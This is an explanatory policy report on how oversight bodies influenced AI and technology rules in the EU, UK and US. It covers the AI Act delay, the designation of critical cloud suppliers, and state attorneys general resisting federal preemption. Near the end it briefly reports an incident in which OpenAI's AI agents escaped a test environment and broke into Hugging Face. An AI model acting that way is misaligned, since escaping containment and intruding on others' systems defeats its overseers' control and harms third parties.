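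The Commission mainly argued that companies could not yet comply sensibly. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and secure, for example, but leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A company that follows the standards can presume that it meets the law. The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities and the bodies that would certify products. Parliament and the Council accepted this argument, writing in the preamble to the final *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that keeping the original date would risk significantly increasing costs.

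This argument is strong because, without standards, each company would have to guess what a regulator or court would accept, and small companies would probably find that hardest. The Commission also thought that the burden of some duties outweighed their benefits. Its example was the requirement that every organisation using AI ensure its staff understand the technology well enough, which applied to a small shop with a chatbot as well as to a bank.

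The Commission consulted the two bodies on 25 November 2025, and they replied on 20 January 2026 with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. They supported the aim of the bill and accepted that some of the reasons for delay were "at least partially objective". Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said in their press release that simplification was welcome "when it clarifies obligations, empowers individuals, and strengthens trust". The two bodies asked for specific corrections and did not oppose the bill as a whole, which probably made it easier for lawmakers to agree with them.

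### What they asked for and what they got

The law, which also bans AI tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent, passed Parliament on 16 June 2026. The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. That was six days before the first high-risk rules would have started.

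| Issue | Commission's proposal | Request by the EDPB and EDPS | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registration of listed systems that providers call exempt | End it | Keep it | Kept, with shorter entries |
| Sensitive data used to correct bias | Allow if "necessary", or "necessary and proportionate" outside high-risk provision | Allow only if strictly necessary | Strictly necessary in all cases |
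| Staff's AI literacy | Replace organisations' duty with official encouragement | Keep organisations' duty | Weaker duty on organisations, plus official support |
| Start of high-risk rules | When standards are ready, by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest | Keep some duties on time and minimise any delay | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| AI Office's exclusive remit | Extend it | Define it clearly and make sure national authorities can get action | Extended, with exceptions and a duty to answer national authorities |
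| AI used by EU institutions | Exclude it from the AI Office's remit in the preamble | Exclude it in a binding article | Preamble only |
| EDPB as observer on the AI Board | No | Yes | No |
| Data protection authorities in EU-level test schemes | No guaranteed role | A role for them, with advice from the EDPB | A role for them, none for the EDPB |
| Lighter duties for mid-sized companies | Yes | Concerned | Yes |

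The most obvious success concerned registration. A company whose system is on the high-risk list can declare it exempt, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Under the 2024 Act, the company must write down its assessment and enter the system in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop the database entry and let authorities ask for the assessment instead. But without the entry, an authority might not know the system exists, and so could hardly ask for its assessment. The EDPB and EDPS also feared that companies would claim the exemption more freely if their claims were not public.

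The Commission estimated that removing the registration requirement would save at most 1,485 companies only €100 a year each, or €148,500 in total. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement in the final law, describing registration as "crucial" for supervision and public accountability.

However, they also removed the requirements for companies to list the countries where they offer the system and to summarise why they consider it exempt. Companies still have to name the legal condition they rely on. Someone who looks up a hiring tool may therefore learn that its maker considers its task narrow and procedural, but not why. Telling the public those reasons was the first benefit of registration that the EDPB and EDPS had mentioned. Regulators have kept most of what they need, since they can still see that the system exists and request the full assessment, but the public has lost useful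 information.

The authorities succeeded more fully on sensitive data, though this may matter less. A company that wants to know whether its software discriminates against an ethnic group may need data on people's ethnicity, which data protection law normally forbids it to process. The 2024 Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, if the processing was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The Commission wanted to extend the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and to drop the word "strictly".

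The EDPB and EDPS accepted the extension because systems outside the high-risk list can discriminate too, but they wanted the word "strictly" restored. They also asked lawmakers to limit the exception to serious kinds of bias and to give examples. The final law makes all three changes. The exception now covers only biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, and the preamble gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits. These limits may restrict companies more than the word "strictly" does, since every draft already required companies to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work.

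The result on AI literacy was roughly a compromise. The old law required organisations that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently. Organisations must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level for anyone. An organisation that offers a short course will probably comply, even if its staff learn little.

### The delay

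The two bodies had little success in limiting the delay, which was the bill's main purpose. They had asked lawmakers to consider keeping some duties, such as those on transparency, on the original schedule. Parliament and the Council instead postponed the main high-risk requirements together, by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products.

Lawmakers did address one of the objections. The Commission had proposed that the rules start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and the EDPB and EDPS questioned whether this movable date would leave companies uncertain. Lawmakers replaced it with fixed dates, but chose the latest ones that the Commission's proposal would have allowed. This gave companies certainty, but the rules can no longer start earlier if the standards are finished sooner.

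The delay also has a permanent effect. The high-risk rules generally do not apply to systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without ever complying. Under the original start date of August 2026, the tool would have had to comply. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In 2021, the EDPB and EDPS objected to the exemption for existing systems.

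Lawmakers had a decent answer to this. Forcing companies to redesign products already in use can cost a lot, and rules that nobody knows how to apply may protect few people. But the Commission shares responsibility for the timetable, because it requests the standards from the standards bodies and publishes much of the official guidance. If the law's deadlines move whenever the standards or guidance are late, there is less pressure to finish them.

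### Who supervises the AI Office

The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The new law also makes it the sole supervisor of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines, and of many systems that companies build on their own models, such as a model developer's own chatbot. The EDPB and EDPS agreed that central supervision made sense for these systems, but worried that national authorities would be powerless if the AI Office did not want to act.

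The law addresses much of this concern. A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request. Within four months, the AI Office must either announce that it intends to use its powers or explain why it will not. This resembles an act-or-explain duty, except that the explanation goes to a contact point in the member state and the AI Office does not have to publish it. A national authority could still make a refusal embarrassing, but only if it is free to disclose the reasons.

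Lawmakers gave the data protection authorities less of what they wanted on AI used by EU institutions. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so if its exclusive remit extended to these systems, the Commission would be overseeing itself. The preamble assigns their oversight to the EDPS, but the EDPB and EDPS wanted this stated in the article on the AI Office's powers, because a preamble helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. The risk of the Commission overseeing itself is probably small, since another article already gives the EDPS this job.

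The EDPB asked for observer status on the AI Board, a committee of national representatives that helps coordinate how countries apply the Act, but did not get it. The Supervisor already has that status. The EDPB also asked for an advisory role in the new EU-level "sandboxes", where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. The law provides for data protection authorities to take part in sandboxes that involve personal data, but it does not mention the EDPB.

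### Whether the opinion made the difference

The negotiators' version of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 May, sets out the Commission's proposal, the amendments by Parliament and the Council, and the draft agreement side by side, which helps show where the changes came from. Parliament and the Council both restored "strictly necessary" for providers of high-risk systems. For other systems, Parliament accepted "necessary", but the Council's stricter wording prevailed. Parliament kept a duty on organisations to support AI literacy, while the Council preferred official encouragement. Parliament also deleted the clause that would have ended registration, and the final agreement omits it.

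All of this happened after the opinion, but that doesn't prove the opinion caused it. "Strictly necessary" and the registration duty were in the 2024 Act, so a legislator could restore them just by rejecting the Commission's change. Campaign groups had also criticised the plan to end registration. Parliament's civil liberties committee shared responsibility for the bill, and its members would probably have been suspicious of the plan even without the opinion.

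Parliament's amendment on sandboxes is the clearest sign that the opinion influenced anyone. It named the EDPB and would have required the AI Office to involve it in EU-level sandboxes that used personal data. The Commission had not proposed this, and few people outside the EDPB had much reason to ask for it, so Parliament very likely took the idea from the opinion. But the negotiators deleted the amendment, and it never became law.

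The preamble to the final law mentions the opinion, but this formality shows only that the Commission consulted the two bodies. The limits on using sensitive data are better evidence of influence. The EDPB and EDPS had asked lawmakers to apply the 2024 Act's description of harmful bias to the extended exception, and both Parliament and the Council did so in similar words. The opinion probably supplied some of the detail and lent credibility to changes that many legislators already favoured. It seems less likely that registration was kept only because of the opinion.

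### Why it helped to have a second audience

The Commission received the advice first, but the European Parliament and the Council could act on it even if the Commission disagreed. Persuading members of Parliament outside the government is less useful in Britain, because a government with a majority can usually defeat amendments it dislikes.

The EU's procedure also makes it easier to keep an existing rule than to add a new one. Parliament and the Council must both accept any change, so either can save an existing rule or block a new one. This fits most of the results. The registration duty already existed, and Parliament's refusal to drop it could have been enough to save it. The ban on biometric identification would have been new, and the Council's resistance was enough to prevent it. The EDPB's role in sandboxes failed in the same way. The original deadlines already existed, but both institutions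 wanted to move them.

The AI Office's duty to answer national authorities is an exception, because it was new and still became law. National governments may have had their own reasons to like it, since it gives their authorities some influence over an EU body. Either institution can also trade a rule it would prefer to keep for something else, which may be how registration survived with shorter entries.

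The procedure gives watchdogs two more chances to persuade someone, but both Parliament and the Council can decide that the watchdogs are wrong. Both had a good claim to do so on the delay, because how long companies should have to prepare is partly a question about costs and risks that elected politicians are supposed to weigh. Parliament also passed the law by a large margin, although more than a quarter of those voting abstained.

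A second bill, which the Commission published on the same day as the AI bill, will test the procedure further. It would change data protection law itself, among other things by narrowing the definition of personal data so that information about a person would not count as personal for a company with no reasonable means of identifying them. In Joint Opinion 2/2026, adopted that February, the EDPB and EDPS urged lawmakers to reject this change, in much firmer terms than they had used about the AI Act.

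The Council took its position on the second bill, on data protection, only in October 2026, three months after the AI changes became law. Legislators had to finish the AI bill quickly because the high-risk rules would otherwise have started on 2 August without the standards, which strengthened the case for accepting the delay. The data protection bill has no comparable deadline. If Parliament and the Council cannot agree on it, the existing definition of personal data remains in force, as the EDPB and EDPS asked.

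## UK financial regulators and the AI suppliers only the Treasury can bring under supervision

Britain's financial regulators already had their law, unlike the EU's data protection authorities, which had to persuade lawmakers to change a bill. By January 2025 the regulators had also finished their rules for the technology companies that banks rely on, but the rules bound nobody until the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, formally named a company. The Treasury named the first four in July 2026.

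The Bank of England looks after the stability of the whole UK financial system, and its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) watches for risks that could spread through that system. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank, checks that banks and insurers are sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a separate body, supervises how firms treat their customers and how markets work.

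### Why shared suppliers worry regulators

A bank that rents computing power from Amazon or Microsoft may well get a more reliable service than it could run itself, but sharing a supplier with other banks creates a difficulty.

Suppose ten banks each use a different supplier, and each supplier fails on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. There are 120 ways to pick three banks out of ten, so the chance that three or more are down on the same day is about 120 × 0.001³, or roughly one day in 23,000 years. Now suppose all ten move to a single supplier that fails on only one day in 2,000. Each bank has half as many outages, but all ten now go down together about once every five and a half years. No individual bank has much reason to object, because its own service has improved.

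On 20 October 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, had an outage that the company blamed on faults at its data centre hub in northern Virginia. The outage disrupted Lloyds Banking Group's online services, the London Stock Exchange Group's data services and the UK tax authority's website, according to *Treasury responds to criticism over delays in designating critical third parties* (Wiles). A minister confirmed in a written answer that the Home Office and the departments for driving licences and for benefits also had problems (Parallel Parliament, *Amazon Web Services*, 2025). A Microsoft outage followed a week later, and PublicTechnology lists NatWest, another large bank, among the organisations reportedly affected.

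AI adds to this dependence. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the FCA, 75% of financial firms said they used AI, and about a third of the uses came from outside suppliers. The three most common suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers firms named and 44% of the AI model providers.

A shared AI model can also cause problems while it is working normally, and a backup data centre would not prevent them. If many firms use the same model to trade, it may lead them all to sell at once, which would make a fall in prices worse.

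### How a supplier comes under supervision

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) began monitoring banks' reliance on outside suppliers in 2017. In 2021 it concluded that relying on a few cloud companies and other critical suppliers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators had more direct oversight of them. The government accepted this in 2022, and the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created a regime for "critical third parties", which are suppliers whose failure could harm many financial firms at once. The regulators can supervise a supplier under this regime only after the Treasury has formally designated it.

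HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) sets out the procedure for designating a company. The regulators normally start it by recommending a company. If the Treasury sees merit in the recommendation, it writes to the company, which usually has three months to respond, and consults the regulators. It then expects to decide within another three months. By law, the Treasury can designate a company only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the company's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how heavily essential activities depend on those services, and how many and what kinds of financial firms use them.

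To designate a company, the Treasury makes regulations naming it. Neither House of Parliament debates or approves them. The regulators can recommend companies, but only the Treasury can designate them, and it can do so without a recommendation.

Once the Treasury has designated a supplier, the three regulators can demand information from it, investigate it, and make and enforce rules for it. These include six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. Tech Monitor reports that designated suppliers must also test their resilience and assess themselves regularly. The 2023 Act lets the regulators give a designated supplier directions and, in extreme cases, stop it from serving financial firms.

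These powers are binding, but a designated company doesn't need a regulator's permission to launch a product. The regulators' joint announcement, FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), stresses that designation is not the same as authorisation. Oversight covers only the resilience of the services that the company sells to UK financial firms. The regime is well suited to outages, but it is less clear that it would cover an AI model that stays online and gives every bank the same bad advice.

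Until the Treasury designates a supplier, the regulators can influence it only through its customers. They can require a bank to check its cloud provider and prepare for an outage, but they cannot impose rules on the provider itself.

### What the oversight bodies said about AI

In April 2025 the FPC named four aspects of AI to watch: its use in banks' and insurers' main financial decisions, its use in markets, the reliability of AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. A year later it found that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that endangered the financial system, but it expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly. It asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on AI agents in payments and markets.

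The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries, had reached similar conclusions. Its 2024 report on AI listed dependence on a few suppliers among the main vulnerabilities, along with correlated behaviour in markets, cyberattacks and badly governed models.

This agreement is worth less than the number of bodies suggests, because they overlap. The FPC and the PRA are both parts of the Bank of England. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, chairs the Financial Stability Board, and the Bank contributed to the Board's reports on AI.

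The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, wrote to AI providers in September 2025 and published their answers in October, according to UK Parliament's *AI in financial services*. The committee's chair, Dame Meg Hillier, wrote to the minister on the day of the AWS outage. By the time the minister appeared before the committee on 4 November, several providers had said they expected the Treasury to designate them.

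The committee published its report on 20 January 2026. It noted that around three-quarters of British financial firms were using AI, and concluded that regulators' "wait-and-see" approach exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It had three main requests:

- The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The FPC should press it to do so if necessary, using its power to make recommendations to the Treasury.
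- The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests specifically on AI, to see how firms would cope with a market shock that AI caused.
- The FCA should publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on what senior managers must do to avoid blame when it causes harm.

### The replies

The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected the committee's description of them (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*). They mainly argued that existing rules already cover AI. Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, whether a person or a program makes the decision. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives answerable for their part of the business. The Bank also has principles, written in 2023 partly with AI in mind, for how banks manage the risks of their models.

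The Bank gave the fullest reply. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Deputy Governor Breeden (2026) denied that the Bank was waiting and listed what it had done, including surveys, roundtables with firms, a forum with industry, and work with other countries on whether AI trading agents might copy one another. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was analysing AI scenarios, which would feed into its wider testing. This falls somewhat short of the separate test the committee wanted.

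The FCA agreed to share examples of good practice. But according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*, it also said its approach had "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance" because AI was changing too fast for those methods.

Much of this activity placed no constraint on firms. A survey or roundtable can help a regulator decide what to require, but it doesn't oblige firms to change anything. Earlier evidence from Lucy Rigby, then the Treasury minister responsible for financial services, also weakened the denial. At the November hearing, an MP suggested that the Bank and the FCA were monitoring AI for now and would step in if something went wrong. Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records that Rigby accepted this description and defended the approach. She added that adopting AI too slowly was a risk.

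The Treasury replied in April that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first designation decisions that year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Hillier told Computer Weekly that the powers were "sitting unused" and said she was perplexed by the Treasury's apparent inertia, though she was less critical of the Bank.

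### The nine companies

The Treasury announced its first designations on 10 July 2026, and they took effect three days later. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. All four said in the press release that they supported the aim or would comply, though companies are unlikely to voice objections in a government announcement.

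On 17 November the Treasury designated five more critical third parties, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, according to Wraight (2026), *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The other three, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, supply technology to financial firms. BlackRock is best known as an asset manager, but it also sells Aladdin, a system that other institutions use to manage investments.

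By December 2026 the Treasury had designated the main cloud companies but no company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also sell access to AI models through their clouds. Whether the regulators can supervise those models depends on which services count as important enough to the financial system. The Treasury tells each company which of its services count when it designates the company, but its July announcement didn't list them.

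Breeden wrote that an AI supplier could be designated if its failure would endanger financial stability. The Bank evidently did not think in April that firms' use of advanced AI had reached that level. On that view, the AI developers were left out because of a judgment about risk, not by mistake. The committee thought it better to have the powers in place before the risk arrived.

### Who was holding things up

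The first designation came eighteen months after the regime began. Outsiders could attribute the delay to regulators who were too timid to act or to a ministry that would not let them. These problems need different remedies. Giving a regulator more powers will achieve little if it doesn't use the ones it has, and criticising it for inaction is unfair if a minister controls whether it can act.

| Power | Who holds it | What had happened |
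|---|---|---|
| Recommend a supplier for designation | The three regulators | Apparently not used by November 2025 |
| Designate a supplier | Treasury | Nine designated, from July 2026 |
| Make rules for designated suppliers | The three regulators | Made in November 2024, but bound nobody until July 2026 |
| Urge the Treasury to designate | FPC | The Bank promised in April 2026 that the FPC would monitor the regime |
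| Run a stress test specifically on AI | Bank and FCA | Bank promised scenario analysis and wider testing |
| Publish guidance on AI for firms | FCA | Promised examples of good practice |

The Treasury was responsible for the formal decision, but the regulators may share the blame for the delay. At the November 2025 hearing, Rigby said that the regulators had to make recommendations before the Treasury's process could begin, and an official added that the process would then take about six months. This implies that the regulators had not yet sent their recommendations, ten months after their own rules took effect. Six months before the July announcement is January 2026, which is consistent with the recommendations arriving after the hearing.

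However, the Treasury's own guidance had said since 2024 that it could act without a recommendation. Gerace (2025), in *UK finance ministry puzzles lawmakers over workings of critical third parties law*, reports that Rigby and the officials were accused at the hearing of misstating how their own law worked. The Treasury could have gone ahead alone, or at least asked the regulators to hurry. Waiting for their advice was probably sensible, since they know far more about which suppliers matter. But when each side can wait for the other, it is hard for outsiders to tell who is responsible.

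The last two rows of the table differ from the others because the Bank and the FCA, which already supervise banks, could have run the tests and written the guidance without asking the Treasury. They chose softer methods, and may have been right to, since detailed guidance on a fast-moving technology can be out of date within a year.

### The case for waiting

The best argument for patience is that banks are already regulated. Each bank is responsible for its suppliers, whether or not they have been designated, and has to plan for their failure. In a written answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services*, the Treasury said that it and the regulators believed the existing framework could regulate AI in finance effectively. Many of the firms that responded to a 2022 consultation by the Bank and the FCA saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely, although firms have an obvious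 interest in avoiding new rules.

Designation also imposes costs on the company, which has to run tests, write reports and respond to three regulators, and some of that expense will reach banks and their customers. Many of these suppliers face similar supervision elsewhere, and after Bloomberg was designated, its European director said that "a coherent global approach will be key". A company should also have a fair chance to argue that it doesn't meet the legal test, and the three months it has to respond are half of the usual timetable.

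There is also a democratic argument for leaving designation to the Treasury. A regulator that could designate companies itself would decide how far its own authority extends, and it might be tempted to extend it whenever it was unsure. It is reasonable to give that decision to an elected government, although the argument is slightly weaker because Parliament does not vote on designations.

These points are stronger for AI than for cloud computing. The FPC concluded in 2021 that critical cloud suppliers needed direct oversight, and the government agreed in 2022. A single bank has little bargaining power over Amazon, and it can't see how many of its competitors depend on the same data centre. Once ministers had accepted that banks could not manage this risk alone, the banks' existing duties were no longer a good reason to delay. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc,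 2026) cites a Treasury finding that more than 65% of UK organisations use the same four cloud providers. The Treasury had already used this 2020 figure when it proposed the regime.

### What moved the Treasury

The order of events suggests that the committee's report did not prompt the Treasury's commitment. Rigby told MPs on 4 November 2025 that the Treasury would designate suppliers within a year. According to Wiles, this was the first time the government had given a date. The report came eleven weeks later and asked for action by the end of 2026, slightly after the deadline the minister had promised.

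The hearing and the AWS outage probably had more influence. The outage gave MPs a concrete example that voters could understand, and much of their criticism at the hearing concerned it. Once Rigby had given a date in public, missing it would have been embarrassing, and the committee could call the minister back to explain. This pressure was fairly mild, but it had a good chance of working because the government had already accepted the policy and ministers only had to finish it.

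Some of the progress would have happened anyway. The rules were ready, the suppliers expected to be designated, and the Treasury had not stated any objection. Rigby was the third minister in the post in just over a year and a half, and Rachel Blake had taken over by July 2026. These changes may have slowed the work more than any doubts about it did.

The EU's experience suggests that the extra step slowed the UK down. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which also began to apply in January 2025, lets three EU-level financial regulators designate critical technology suppliers themselves, without waiting for a ministry. They named 19 in November 2025, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025), almost eight months before the Treasury named its first four. This one comparison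 can't establish that the extra step caused the delay, especially if the British regulators took most of 2025 to make their recommendations.

The Treasury describes designation as a rolling programme, so AI developers could be designated later. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) quotes Blake as expecting only a small number of designations overall. On the usual timetable, if the regulators recommended an AI developer for designation in December 2026, they could not supervise it until about June 2027.

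## State watchdogs and federal preemption in the United States: mortgages in 2004, AI since 2025

Britain's financial regulators had to wait for the Treasury to give them authority over a supplier, whereas American states can write and enforce their own laws without permission. But federal law can sometimes displace a state's law or its enforcement, which is called preemption. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so a court must disregard a state law that conflicts with it. A president's policy does not count as federal law, but a statute does, and so does an agency's regulation if Congress gave the agency power to make it.

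State attorneys general are the officials with the most to lose from federal preemption. Each is a state's chief lawyer, and voters elect 43 of the 50. They can investigate companies and sue them under state consumer law, and often do so together. In 2002 Household International, a large mortgage lender, agreed to pay up to $484 million to settle complaints from attorneys general and bank supervisors in all 50 states.

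### How a federal regulator exempted its own banks

The complaints against Household concerned predatory lending, which means lending on terms, such as hidden fees or heavy penalties for early repayment, that strip homeowners of their savings. North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law against predatory lending in 1999, and more than twenty states followed.

An American bank gets its charter, or licence to operate, from either a state or the federal government. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury Department, charters and supervises national banks, the federally chartered kind. In early 2003 one of them, National City, asked the OCC whether it had to obey Georgia's new lending law. That summer the OCC decided that the bank didn't have to, and in January 2004 it issued two regulations that extended the exemption to national banks in every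 state.

The first regulation rested on old statutes that let national banks make loans secured by property, subject to the OCC's rules. The OCC reasoned that states could not "obstruct, impair, or condition" a lending power granted by Congress. State rules on licences, loan terms and disclosures therefore no longer applied to national banks' mortgages. General state laws on contracts, fraud and crime still applied if they affected lending only incidentally.

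The second regulation concerned enforcement. A Civil War-era statute largely reserves the powers to inspect and supervise national banks, called "visitorial" powers, for federal authorities. The OCC interpreted this as barring state officials from suing a national bank, even under state laws that still bound it. States had also been licensing and inspecting mortgage companies owned by national banks, but an earlier OCC rule gave those companies the same protection.

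Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, later wrote that all 50 attorneys general and all 50 state banking superintendents had fought the rules. The OCC had to consider their objections and explain why it rejected them, and it did. Their unanimity had no further legal effect. The OCC issued the nationwide rule less than a year after National City asked its question.

The OCC had respectable reasons for preemption. Complying with different rules in each of forty states is expensive for a bank, which makes loans more expensive for some borrowers and unavailable to others. Credit rating agencies had already refused to rate some securities backed by Georgia mortgages because of that state's law, until Georgia amended it in 2003. The OCC also saw little evidence of predatory lending by national banks. It had examiners in the large ones year-round, and its new rule prohibited loans that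 relied mainly on the value of the house and ignored the borrower's ability to repay.

But the OCC gets its funding from fees on the banks it supervises, so it gains when banks choose a national charter. Soon after the 2004 rules, three large banks with more than $1 trillion in combined assets announced that they would switch from state to national charters. The switches raised the OCC's annual budget by about 15%, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash of 2008. The OCC may have fully believed its legal argument, but it was deciding the limits of authority for state regulators, its competitors.

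### What the Supreme Court and Congress gave back

The states lost at first. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), Michigan's financial regulator wanted to keep registering and inspecting a mortgage company that had become a subsidiary of a national bank. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the National Bank Act protected the bank's mortgage business from this state oversight, whether the bank ran it directly or through a subsidiary.

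The states did better in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009). In 2005 Spitzer had asked several national banks for unpublished lending data because the public figures suggested that black and Hispanic borrowers were paying more. The OCC and a banking association sued to stop him. The other 49 states supported New York, which won the main point by five to four. The Court ruled that an attorney general could sue a national bank to enforce a state law that still applied to it, but could not demand its records on his own authority before suing. The ruling restored this enforcement power but left the banks' exemption from state lending laws in place.

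Congress narrowed the exemption in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. The OCC may now displace a state consumer finance law only if the law discriminates against national banks, "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers, or conflicts with another federal statute. It must normally examine laws case by case and have substantial evidence for its conclusion. Congress also removed the protection of subsidiaries, which undid *Watters*, and wrote the result of *Cuomo* into the statute. The Act came more than six years after the OCC's rules, long after the mortgage boom had ended.

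### Whether preemption made mortgages worse

*The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis*, published in 2012 by Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and Alan White, is the best-known study of the question. The 2004 rules had created something like an experiment, because they freed national banks from strong state lending laws that still applied to competing lenders, but changed very little for either group in states without such laws.

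Ding and his co-authors used this to compare the loans of exempted lenders with those of lenders still under state law, before and after the change. A simple before-and-after comparison would have confused the effect of preemption with the general fall in lending standards, which affected nearly everyone between 2004 and 2006. They found that the risk of default rose more on loans from exempted lenders in states with strong laws. The pattern was clearer for some types of mortgage than for others, so no single figure captures the effect.

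This design has weaknesses. Banks chose their charters, and those that wanted to make riskier loans may have preferred the federal one. The exempted banks may also have attracted borrowers who differed in ways that loan files don't record. On the other hand, if the remaining lenders loosened their own terms to keep up, the comparison group got worse as well, and the study would understate the damage.

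Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found signs of this in *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2019). After 2004, national banks in states with lending laws made more loans with penalties for early repayment, and competing lenders turned to other risky features that state law didn't restrict. In an earlier working paper, *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2014), Di Maggio and Kermani estimated that preemption raised annual lending by 11% in counties where national banks were strongest, compared with those where they were weakest. House prices and employment there rose faster during the boom and fell more sharply afterwards.

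John Dugan, who ran the OCC from 2005 to 2010, thought the states were blaming the wrong lenders. He told the Commission that national banks and their subsidiaries had made only about 12% of the riskier mortgages of 2005 to 2007. Lenders that the states were free to regulate had made many of the rest. Lisa Madigan, the attorney general of Illinois, cited a higher share, almost 32% of subprime loans in 2006, but it included loans by federal savings institutions, which had a different federal regulator with its own preemption rules.

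A rough calculation supports Dugan on the direct effect. Suppose that national banks made 12% of risky loans, that half of those loans were in states with strong laws, and that preemption raised defaults on that half by a fifth. If national banks' loans otherwise defaulted about as often as other lenders', total defaults on risky loans would rise by 0.12 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1.2%. Using Madigan's share instead of 12% raises the result to only 3.2%. Preemption could have had a much larger effect only through its influence on other lenders and on house prices, which Di Maggio and Kermani tried to measure.

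The state laws may not have been very strong either. Giang Ho and Anthony Pennington-Cross found in *The Impact of Local Predatory Lending Laws on the Flow of Subprime Credit* (2006) that the typical law had little effect on the amount of subprime lending, though the strictest laws had a considerable effect. Exempting a bank from a weak law can't do much harm. The states were probably right that preemption would make some lending worse, but preemption was not a main cause of the crisis.

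### The attorneys general and the AI moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives added a clause to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their laws on AI for ten years. Unlike the OCC, they had no federal rule to replace the state laws. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to object. The House passed the bill anyway, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

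State legislators, Republican governors and child-safety campaigners lobbied against the moratorium, as did the attorneys general, and a last-minute compromise between two Republican senators collapsed the day before the vote. The margin of the vote overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, voted to remove it once it had clearly failed. The most useful thing about the attorneys general's letter was probably its Republican signatures, which made it easier for Republican senators to treat the moratorium as an attack on their own states.

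Preemption came up again that autumn, when House leaders, publicly encouraged by President Trump, considered adding it to the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). The attorneys general wrote again, and Republican leaders left preemption out of the bill.

The attorneys general have also written to the companies. The table lists their main joint letters on AI since 2025. It counts attorneys general, not states, because officials from the District of Columbia and US territories sign too.

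| Date | Recipient | Signatories | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Congress | 40 | Reject the ten-year moratorium |
| August 2025 | AI companies | 44 | Protect children from sexualised chatbots |
| November 2025 | Congress | 36 | Keep preemption out of the defence bill |
| December 2025 | AI companies | 42 | Stop chatbots from flattering users into delusions |
| September 2026 | Congress | 26 | Regulate AI, without preempting the states |

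ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) undercounts the states by one. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa.

The last letter had 26 signatures, down from 40, but it also asked for much more. It followed a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The signatories wanted federal safety standards, government investigation of incidents, and international cooperation to pace the technology. An attorney general could reject all of these proposals and still oppose preemption, so the fall in signatures doesn't necessarily mean that opposition to preemption had weakened. The coalition had, however, become much more partisan. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to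 Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) mentions just one Republican in it.

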